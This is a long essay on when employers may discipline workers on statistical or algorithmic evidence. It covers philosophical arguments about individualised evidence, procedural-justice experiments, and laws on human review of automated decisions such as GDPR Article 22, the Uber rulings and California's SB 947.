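Suppose 100 operators drive forklifts on one shift. A switch in each truck detects whether the driver has fastened the seat belt, but the software keeps only the total, which shows that 95 drove unbelted. The employer picks one operator at random and charges him with driving unbelted. It knows nothing else about him, so the probability that he did is 95 per cent.

Most people would hesitate to punish him on that evidence. The case is based on one that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. In Cohen's version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid, and the organisers sue one spectator because he probably got in without paying.

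On another shift, half the operators drive unbelted, and a supervisor says she saw a particular operator without a belt. If supervisors are right about this 90 per cent of the time, the probability that he was unbelted is 90 per cent. Many employers would warn him on her word. But of every 100 warnings given on evidence like hers, about ten would go to innocent people, compared with about five for warnings based on the count. The objection to the count therefore can't be that it leads to too many mistakes.

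### Evidence that depends on what the person did

Some philosophers think the count is the wrong kind of evidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An employer may punish someone for an act only on evidence that is suitably connected to whether that person did it.
2. The count is not suitably connected to whether this operator drove unbelted.
3. Therefore the employer may not punish him on the count alone, however high the percentage.

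Judith Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that evidence must be causally connected to the conduct it is used to prove. Seeing the operator unbelted led the supervisor to say that he was, so his conduct helps to explain her evidence. It is harder to explain why the count fails this test, because if he was unbelted, his own switch added one to the total, which is a causal connection of a sort. Thomson required an *appropriate* causal connection, so the explanation depends on what "appropriate" excludes.

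In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher avoid this difficulty by asking what would have happened if the accused person were innocent. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. (A detector's sensitivity is different: it is the share of violations the detector flags.) If the operator had worn his belt, the supervisor probably wouldn't have reported him. The count would have dropped only from 95 to 94, and the employer would have charged him anyway.

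They also explain why this matters when deciding on a punishment. If the employer punishes people based on the count, an operator who fastens his belt is about as likely to be punished as one who doesn't, so the penalty gives him no reason to fasten it. This is a strong point in a workplace, where penalties are mainly meant to make people work more safely. But it shows that the policy is useless, not that it wrongs the operator. Anyone who thinks the operator has a complaint of his own, because he would be punished for what 95 other people may have done, needs a further argument.

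The delivery driver's score is better evidence than the forklift count because it comes from her own van. If she had braked gently, the tracker would not have recorded five hard stops. But it would have recorded the same stops whether she braked for children or because she wasn't looking, so the score alone can't establish whether she was at fault.

Suppose her manager reasons that 70 per cent of hard stops are unjustified, so hers probably were too. He would be treating her like the forklift operator, using other people's conduct to decide what she did. The score alone gives him a good reason to ask her about the braking, but it doesn't justify a warning for careless driving.

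### Whether all evidence rests on generalisations

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that evidence about individuals is not fundamentally different from statistics, because all evidence rests on generalisations. An employer believes the supervisor because people with good eyesight usually see correctly from 20 metres away, and it believes footage because cameras of that type usually work. Nobody can therefore meet a worker's demand to be judged purely as an individual.

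In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) contrasts predictive algorithms, which get their authority from facts about populations, with a legal tradition that gets its credibility from careful evaluation of the individual. She concludes that using such algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Schauer's reply is a problem for anyone who draws this contrast too sharply, because careful evaluation of an individual also depends on facts about populations, such as how often witnesses are mistaken.

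The reply is less effective against the argument from sensitivity, which allows evidence to rely on generalisations. Unlike a generalisation about the whole shift, a generalisation about supervisors' eyesight connects what the supervisor reports to what the operator did.

Schauer's defenders could still say that an employer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should prefer a 95 per cent count to a 90 per cent witness. That is true, and anyone who rejects the count has to accept a few more mistakes. In most workplaces those extra mistakes are few because the choice hardly ever arises. An employer with a switch in every truck could record which truck each signal came from. If it punishes an operator on the total instead, the operator suffers because the employer didn't bother to keep those records.

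### Punishing past conduct and removing a present risk

The employer could instead stop every forklift at the start of the next shift and check the belts, without punishing anyone. The count easily justifies this, even though at least five operators did nothing wrong, because the check accuses nobody and takes each of them a minute.

A 95 per cent probability seems too little to justify warning a forklift operator, but much weaker evidence can be enough when the danger is serious. Suppose keeping the delivery driver's van off the road for a day costs £200, and a van with faulty brakes has a 1 in 50 chance each day of a collision costing £200,000. Faulty brakes would then cost £4,000 a day on average, so the employer should ground the van if the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent.

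A warning is justified only if the worker did something to deserve it. A van can't be treated unfairly, so grounding it is justified if the expected harm from keeping it in service outweighs the disruption, even if its brakes turn out to be sound.

Employers can't answer drivers' complaints about a punishment by calling it a precaution. A delivery driver suspended without pay "while we look into it" loses the same wages as she would if the employer had found her at fault. One test of whether a measure is preventive is whether the employer would do the same to someone who posed the same risk through no fault of their own. Sending a driver home on full pay when a monitor suggests she is dangerously tired would pass this test, but stopping her pay because of a low score probably wouldn't.

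Dismissing a driver to prevent future collisions is harder to justify. In the earlier example, where drivers below the threshold had twice the usual risk, 98 out of 100 would still have no collision in the period. If an employer dismissed all 100, every one of them would lose their job to prevent two collisions, when coaching or a different route might prevent some of those collisions with much less harm to the drivers.

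The employer also has its own reason to hear from the driver, because it wants to prevent accidents. If the van's brakes are faulty and the employer suspends her without asking what happened, it will probably give the same van to a colleague.

### Judging each case on its merits

Many calls for human involvement are based on the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this *individual justice* and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it.

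A score alone can't justify acting against a worker, because the formula's weights were set before the events it scores. If a delivery driver is flagged for braking hard on a school's street, for example, a manager can ask whether the usual weight for hard braking makes sense in that case.

A drawback of letting managers weigh drivers' explanations is that managers judge them differently. Suppose two managers each hear 100 drivers with the same mix of explanations, and one excuses 40 while the other excuses 15. For at least 25 of every 100 drivers, the result would depend on which manager was on duty. Binns treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate dimensions of justice, and asks how employers and public bodies can accommodate individual justice alongside them.

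Binns also warns that using human judgement in only some cases may give people unequal amounts of individual justice. Suppose an employer asks managers to review scores between 75 and 85, and lets the software suspend anyone below 75. A driver who scored 74 and had braked for a child would be suspended automatically, while one who scored 76 and had a poor excuse would get to talk to a manager.

A formula consistently applies the same rule, but only to the data it records, so it can treat two drivers alike when only one had a good reason to brake, such as avoiding a child. A manager who hears from both drivers and treats them differently may be more consistent than the software, provided she would treat the next driver who braked for a child the same way.

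That condition suggests that judging a case always involves some comparison with others. If the delivery driver is excused because there were children in the road, so is anyone else who braked in the same circumstances, and a manager who denies this hasn't given a reason. When a manager writes down her reasons, other managers can follow or challenge her decision, which should reduce the difference between the one who excuses 40 and the one who excuses 15. But as the reasons accumulate they turn into rules, and somebody must still be able to notice when a rule doesn't fit a case.

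### Two reasons to hear a worker

One reason to hear the delivery driver is that she may correct the decision. On this view, a hearing is valuable only insofar as it makes decisions more accurate, so an employer could reasonably drop it if it never changed a result.

The other reason is that she is owed a hearing, whatever the result. Suppose clear footage shows a different driver typing a message at 50 miles an hour, and he admits it. Nothing he says is likely to save his job, but it still seems wrong for his employer to dismiss him by text message and refuse to speak to him. That treats him like faulty equipment, when he is a person who can understand an accusation and answer it.

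A sceptic could reply that asking a worker for his side of the story is no kindness if the employer has already decided to ignore it. This is a good objection to pretending that the outcome is open, but a weaker one if the employer tells him that dismissal is almost certain, explains why and listens to his answer. He might also mention something that matters to other people, for example that dispatchers expect drivers to reply to messages on the road.

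The two reasons support different kinds of hearing. If accuracy is all that matters, a well-designed form could sometimes work better than a conversation with a nervous driver. But if the employer owes the driver an answer, someone responsible for the decision has to give her one. Legal rights to a hearing draw on both reasons.

### What makes a decision seem fair

Psychologists have tested whether people value a say only because it might get them a better result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and P. Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it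 fairer than those who never spoke did. A feeling of control accounted for only part of the benefit of having a say.

Evidence from an actual workplace gives less support to the idea that people value speaking for its own sake. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting in their organisation. Having a say made the process seem fairer by giving workers a sense of control, but the survey did not confirm that expressing their views had a value of its own. A survey of that size could easily miss a small effect. Workers who have to live with a budget may also care more about influence than students taking part in a short laboratory study.

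Other researchers have asked how people feel when software makes the decision. Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, gave people descriptions of personnel decisions that differed in whether humans or an algorithm made them. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7:

| Participants | Decision | Humans decide | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online participants | Promotions or layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 |
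| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 |

In the first experiment, participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than managers did, but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. They seem to have objected to what the algorithm left out, which is also the delivery driver's complaint.

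The university experiment is the most realistic of the three, because the employees knew that their employer was about to change its personnel practices. It is also the one in which the difference between humans and the algorithm was smallest, at 0.17 points. Emphasising qualities such as leadership instead of measures such as hours worked made a larger difference, of 0.28 points. Even the human team scored below the midpoint of the scale. A manager who reads out a safety index and applies the threshold may therefore seem hardly fairer than the software. (Only about 16 per cent of the staff took part, so they may not be typical of the university.)

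The students read about a review in which employees recorded a video to put their performance figures in context, and either a manager or an algorithm evaluated both. The students still thought the algorithm would be worse at taking context into account. An employer that adds a box for the driver's account but has software assess it shouldn't expect her to feel heard.

Newman and colleagues also asked 189 people about four ways of setting bonuses. Participants thought processes driven mainly by an algorithm were less fair than those driven mainly by people. The algorithm-driven processes included one in which staff could adjust the result by up to 10 per cent, and the people-driven processes included one in which staff could consult an algorithm. In four studies of recruitment, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues similarly found that people in the role of applicant thought algorithm-driven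 selection was less fair than selection by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help.

### A right to object or a person in the loop

These experiments might suggest that adding a person makes an automated decision seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* with 267 people who read about Kim, a fictional applicant who had been refused a bank loan. In some versions the process was fully automated, and in others a bank employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to contest the refusal, could object and supply new information, or could ask a different person to decide again.

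Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and the two ways of contesting it did not differ significantly. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The results were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did, which is evidence that it had no effect.

A right to contest didn't satisfy people either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without that right, and at −0.81 and −0.65 with the two versions of it. All three groups also rated Kim's influence over the outcome negatively.

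A later study from the same university, Delft, found that a human could make a large difference. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 others a scheme for detecting illegal holiday rentals. An AI system either decided whether to send the owner a warning letter or flagged the property for a civil servant, who evaluated the case and decided.

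Participants rated the civil servant working with AI as more able, more benevolent and more honest than AI alone, though benevolence ratings were below zero for both, at −0.49 for the civil servant with AI and −1.68 for AI alone. People who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to see the process as fair. Neither the type of system (fixed rules or probabilities) nor the data it used (public records or camera footage) had a significant effect of its own on how honest the decision-maker seemed.

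The two Delft results are compatible. The bank employee checked only uncertain cases, so a participant had no reason to think anyone had looked at Kim's case. The civil servant evaluated each flagged property and made the final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation for the different results, and add that they also measured people's views differently the second time. The studies differed in other ways too, including that one involved a bank and the other a public authority, so they can't show that the person's role explains the different results. If it does, an employer gains little by telling the delivery driver that "a human oversees the system", because she would want to know whether a person decided her case.

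Except for the production workers and the students with a goal to meet, these participants were all judging descriptions, and nobody lost a loan, a bonus or a job. Someone whose rent depends on the decision may care more about getting a favorable result and less about who decides.

### Hearings that change nothing

The students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had set the goal were, in effect, heard too late to change it, but being heard still made the procedure seem fairer. *Action or opportunity* reports that merely having the chance to speak can have this effect. In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, that chance predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they actually spoke did not.

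An employer could therefore raise its fairness ratings by adding a comment box that nobody reads. The ratings still matter, because workers who think a review is unfair may stop reporting hazards, and the university employees felt less committed to an employer that would use the algorithm. But ratings can't show whether the employer got a decision right or gave a worker what it owed her. The production workers also seem to have valued a say for the control it gave them, so they might stop appreciating the comment box once they noticed that their comments changed nothing.

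Suppose the delivery driver's manager signs the warning before the meeting, then listens politely for twenty minutes while she describes the school, the scanner and the brakes. She might feel that he treated her fairly, but he would have punished her without considering her answer, and the van would go out again the next morning despite what she said about the brakes.

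## What the law requires of human review

A manager who signs a warning against a driver before hearing her side has treated her badly, but whether he has broken the law depends on the country, who employs her and what the warning leads to. Data protection law deals mainly with whether a person took a real part in the decision, and employment law with whether the worker could answer the accusation. Few laws cover what the reviewer has to check.

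### When a person's part is enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A worker doesn't have to object first, even though the article calls this a right. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the Advocate General who advised the EU's Court of Justice on the article in 2023 read it as a general prohibition, as the EU's data protection authorities had before him.

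An employer can still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Consent rarely helps an employer, because a worker who fears for her job can't freely refuse.

Dismissing a driver clearly has legal effects, while reminding her to fasten her seat belt clearly does not. A written warning is harder to classify, since it may have no immediate consequences but make it easier to dismiss her later.

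An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends. Uber relied on a more careful version of this arrangement when it defended itself in Amsterdam. It had told four drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final, and three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information, and both had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted in March 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

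On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff, who worked remotely from Kraków in Poland, had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not shown how well qualified its reviewers were or how much they knew, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which reviewers spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. Uber's privacy notice also weakened its case, because the notice described closing the accounts of suspected fraudsters as an automated decision.

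The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", the phrase Atkinson and Collins later quoted. The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, nobody disputed this, and the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, and the court had only a description of a procedure. Two people who look at the same fraud signal can agree without either learning anything new, so an interview with each driver would have been much better evidence. Uber's staff may still have investigated the three drivers thoroughly, and a spokesperson said afterwards that the company had "robust processes", including meaningful human review. The ruling does not establish that Article 22 always requires an interview, because the court treated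 the missing conversations as one of several signs that no person had really made the decisions.

### When a score is already a decision

In the Uber case, the company's own staff stood between the software and the driver. A German case concerned a score that one company calculated and others acted on. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it and got only a basic description, because the agency regarded the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, since the banks chose whom to lend to.

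The Court of Justice rejected this on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Advocate General had recommended this test, reasoning, as Biber describes, that a score can predetermine the bank's answer so thoroughly that the bank's part becomes a formality. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might never get an explanation of the score, because the bank couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

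The court's reasoning seems to carry over to a safety index, though the comparison isn't exact. A vendor usually calculates driver scores on the employer's behalf, while SCHUFA worked for itself and sold the results. An employer that suspends 97 of every 100 drivers who fall below 85 is still drawing strongly on the index, even if a manager signs the letters. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear how often a manager would have to depart from the score before the score no longer counted as the decision.

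The Amsterdam court's other two rulings of 4 April 2023 show that Article 22 can cover decisions that each have only a small effect. Six drivers had asked Uber for their data, and three had asked Ola, another ride-hailing company. The court found that several of the companies' systems made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, including those that assigned rides, set prices and calculated how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Although one fare makes little difference to a driver's income, Uber's pricing applied to every passenger, and the court found that "taken as a whole" it affected drivers considerably. A safety index that cuts a driver's bonus by a few pounds every week might be significant for the same reason.

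Drivers subject to such decisions can also demand an explanation. In 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described as the first time a Dutch court recognised this right. The appeal court required the companies to disclose which factors they had considered and how much weight each carried in aggregate, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber and Ola objected that fraudsters and competitors would exploit the information, but the court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

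The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Oddly, the narrow reading also means that the more genuine the human review is, the less the employer has to explain. The driver whom Uber had interviewed was the one whose request for information failed. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows this gap by giving people a right to an explanation when someone takes a significant decision based on the output of certain AI systems.

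### A fine for automatic suspensions

Regulators have since applied Article 22 on a much larger scale. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a French complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily closed accounts for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently closed accounts for low customer ratings.

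Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that some of the fraud suspicions arose because Uber's systems classified a driver's detour as an unnecessary one taken to inflate the fare. A detour around a closed road could look much the same in the data. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent ones. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber plans to appeal, but if the fine stands, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that a suspension is temporary.

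### Weaker rules in Britain and proposals in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. The new provisions define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or conduct. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

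The British test for a person's involvement is therefore similar to the one in Amsterdam, but employers who fail it face milder consequences. They may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the worker, let her make representations, and allow her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or union membership. Software that suspends a driver for hard braking would usually fall under the looser rules, but a fatigue monitor might fall under the stricter ones if its recordings of a driver's body count as health data.

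The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help employers, because a worker can currently argue that software isn't necessary for a decision that managers long made without it. Workers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The existing article applies until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.

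### Whether the worker must be heard

The GDPR includes a limited right to be heard. Under Article 22(3), an employer that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent to have software make a decision about a worker must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a manager takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the worker has no right under it to be heard. The Uber ruling gives employers a reason to talk to workers, because a conversation is good evidence of a real review, but it doesn't give workers a right to that conversation.

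Employment law fills part of the gap. Article 7 of Convention 158 (1982) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, covers dismissal for conduct or performance. The employer must first give the worker an opportunity to defend himself against the allegations, unless it can't reasonably be expected to do so. The rule applies whether the allegation is theft or a low safety index, and whether a person or a computer made it. But it covers only dismissal, so it doesn't protect a driver who loses a bonus or a week's shifts.

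The convention also binds only countries that have ratified it, which include France, Spain and Australia but not Britain or the United States. When Australia's Fair Work Commission decides whether a dismissal was unfair, it has to consider whether the employer gave the worker a chance to respond. British tribunals also normally expect a meeting before a dismissal, but employees generally need a minimum period of service before they can bring a claim.

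Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without a hearing, but many public employers can't. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the case of James Loudermill, a school security guard who had stated on his application that he had no felony convictions. The board discovered a conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. Loudermill said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour.

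State law allowed the board to dismiss him only for cause, and the court held that this gave him a property interest in his job, which the Constitution protects. Before dismissing a worker, an employer in that position has to tell him the charges, explain its evidence and let him present his side. The hearing can be brief if a fuller one follows. It only has to establish whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and support dismissal.

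The court's reasoning fits automated reviews well. The record of Loudermill's conviction was accurate, as a record of hard braking may be, but it could not show whether he had lied. The court added that even when the facts are clear, it may be unclear whether dismissal is appropriate, and that a worker's only real chance to persuade the employer may come before the dismissal. If keeping a worker on the job until the hearing would be dangerous, the court said, the employer can suspend him with pay.

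*Loudermill* therefore limits how a public employer can apply a table of penalties. Arizona's transport department prescribes dismissal for a third seat-belt alert. If one of its drivers can be dismissed only for cause, the department must first let her explain, for example, that the buckle sensor was broken. *Loudermill* does not settle how much of a hearing the department owes her before suspending her without pay. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed a public university to suspend a police officer without pay or a prior hearing after he was arrested and charged with a drug offence. A safety alert is much weaker grounds for suspension than a criminal charge, so an employer could not safely assume that the same exception covers it.

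People who work through apps have had fewer of these protections, because platforms often treat them as self-employed. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers them whatever their status. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker.

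The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. The directive also protects the people who oversee the systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding a decision. The right to discuss a decision also covers decisions that software only supported, unlike the right to an explanation in the Amsterdam rulings.

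But the conversation comes after the decision, so a courier could lose her account on Monday, talk to the contact person on Wednesday and wait until the following week for an answer. The directive also doesn't cover drivers employed by ordinary delivery companies, even if their software closely resembles Uber's.

### What the reviewer must check

California has gone further than most places in regulating human review itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 but signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described SB 947 as the first such law in the United States.

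The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers computational processes that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. A safety index almost certainly qualifies. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

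The employer must also send the worker a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. In the notice, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone she can contact. She can request a meaningful description of the data about her that the system used.

All of these duties depend on the word "primarily", which the statute does not define. An employer could argue that its manager gave the score 40 per cent of the weight and the driver's file the rest. The burden of proof makes this argument harder. Once someone shows that a system was used for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissal, though it mentions dismissal a few words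 later. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier draft, and an employer's lawyer may try to exploit the inconsistency.

The earlier draft of the bill was much stronger. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in May, when it covered independent contractors and let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their data for the past 12 months. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature removed these parts, changing "worker" to "employee" and dropping the right to sue and the references to deactivating accounts. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill would impose heavy compliance costs and regulate even low-risk software.

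The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the remaining provisions. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of losing a job, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The law doesn't apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management in some other way. It also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal rules or contracts on developing aircraft or products for defence and national security.

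### Whether re-reading the data is corroboration

In ordinary usage, one piece of evidence corroborates another only if it could have contradicted it. A manager who adds up the same seven flags and gets the same score has checked only the arithmetic. But SB 947 allows the reviewer to use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS means automated decision system. The reviewer may instead use evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews. CDF Labor Law's guide for employers, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), at one point tells managers that they will need to review all of these, but the enacted text does not require any of them.

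How much this weakens the law depends on which of the system's data the reviewer looks at again. Watching the video footage can test the flag, because the reviewer may see that the software mislabelled a scanner, although the footage can't show anything that happened outside the camera's view. A reviewer who consults the list of flags learns only what the software concluded.

One argument against accepting the list comes from the statute's definition of output, which is broad enough to include any information or classification that a system generates. If the camera software and the scoring formula form one system, the flags are part of its output, and an employer can't corroborate output with itself. If they are two systems, the flags are data used to produce the score, and re-reading them appears to be enough. It would be strange for a worker's protection to depend on whether her employer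 bought its cameras and scoring software as one product.

The bill's history favours the employer. The May version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", and the legislature removed those words, which suggests it meant to accept less. But the law also forbids an employer to use output that nobody can corroborate. If any second look at the same list counted as review, that prohibition would hardly ever apply, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The better reading is probably that a reviewer can rely on the system's raw data but must examine it in a way that could show the output to be wrong. No court has yet had to decide this.

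The statute does not require the reviewer to talk to the worker. The list of optional sources includes "witness interviews", which presumably could include an interview with the accused driver, but the employer only has to notify her once it has decided. A reviewer who doesn't talk to her may also find it hard to conclude that the output is incomplete, since she is often the person who knows what is missing.

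California's privacy regulations set a further test for employers large enough to fall under the state's consumer privacy law. Human review counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer does not meet all three conditions, the employer may have to treat the system as one that replaces human decisions and meet extra duties to inform workers about it.

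### The EU's AI Act and other pending rules

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system and the people assigned to watch it. It classes AI as high-risk if it is used to monitor and evaluate workers or to decide on promotion and dismissal. A formula that subtracts points from 100 may be too simple to count as AI, but the software that recognises a phone in a driver's hand almost certainly counts.

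Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it), and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, an employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also inform workers and their representatives before using the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

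None of this requires anyone to check a particular flag against other evidence. The Act requires two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of biometric identification, but it has no equivalent rule for employment. A trained manager with full authority to override a safety index could comply with Articles 14 and 26 without ever asking about the brakes. The rules will not apply to him until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026.

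The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could matter more to ordinary employees, because it is meant to cover more than platform work. A leaked draft would bar employers from dismissing workers by algorithm. The draft may change before it is formally proposed, and any proposal needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. If the ban becomes law, courts will have to decide whether a manager who always follows the algorithm's score has made the dismissal decision himself, a question they already face under Article 22.

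In February 2026 the New South Wales parliament passed an amendment to its workplace safety law requiring businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that digital systems for allocating work don't put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses have to consider whether a system produces excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive monitoring. The amendment also provides for union officials to inspect such systems when they suspect a breach. It doesn't give a driver the right to a hearing about her score. But whatever the employer decides about the driver, it may be breaking safety law if its routing software leaves drivers no time to park before they scan a parcel.

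### The delivery driver under different laws

Suppose the delivery driver's employer wants to dismiss her because her score is 80 and the threshold is 85. Her rights under the main rules on automated decisions and hearings depend heavily on where she works. Ordinary dismissal law may give her other rights.

| If she is | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in the Netherlands | A person must take a real part, unless an exception applies | She can contest a decision that software took alone |
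| An employee in Britain | Software can usually decide alone | She can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result |
| A courier for an app in the EU | A person must decide | Written reasons, a contact person and a reply to a request for review within two weeks |
| An American city employee with a protected job | She must learn the charges and evidence and have a chance to reply | Often a fuller hearing |
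| An employee in California from July 2027 | A person must corroborate the score if the employer relies primarily on it | A notice, a contact and a description of her data |

The city employee has the strongest position, because she can mention the school, the scanner and the brakes while her employer can still change its mind. But the employer only has to listen to her, and none of these rules expressly requires anyone to check the van's maintenance log.

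How well California's law would protect her depends on what the reviewer checks. If he watches the footage and sees a parcel scanner, he will find that the two phone flags are wrong. Without them her score rises from 80 to 90, above the threshold, and the employer can't use the original score to dismiss her. If he only re-reads the list of flags, he will confirm the score of 80.

Suppose instead that she was holding a phone, and the record is missing only her report of faulty brakes. The footage would confirm all seven flags, and her employer could lawfully send the notice. She might then call the contact person and mention the brakes for the first time, but the statute doesn't require that person to have the power to reverse the decision.

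## What reviewers do with scores in practice

Laws that require a human reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer can tell whether the system got a case right. A reviewer can fail by accepting an incorrect score or overriding a correct one.

Suppose a manager reviews 100 drivers who fell below the threshold, and 90 of them deserve the warning that the system recommends. If she confirms all 100 warnings, she makes 10 mistakes. If she instead cancels 6 of the 10 undeserved warnings but also 9 deserved ones, she makes 13 mistakes. She may still have done more good than harm, since warning an innocent driver is arguably worse than excusing a careless one. But an employer that counts only the 6 corrections will think its reviews work better than they do.

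Researchers have studied both errors mainly in medicine, hiring, lending, policing, courts and child welfare. The people they studied weren't judging how safely someone drives, so the results are only indirect evidence of what safety managers do.

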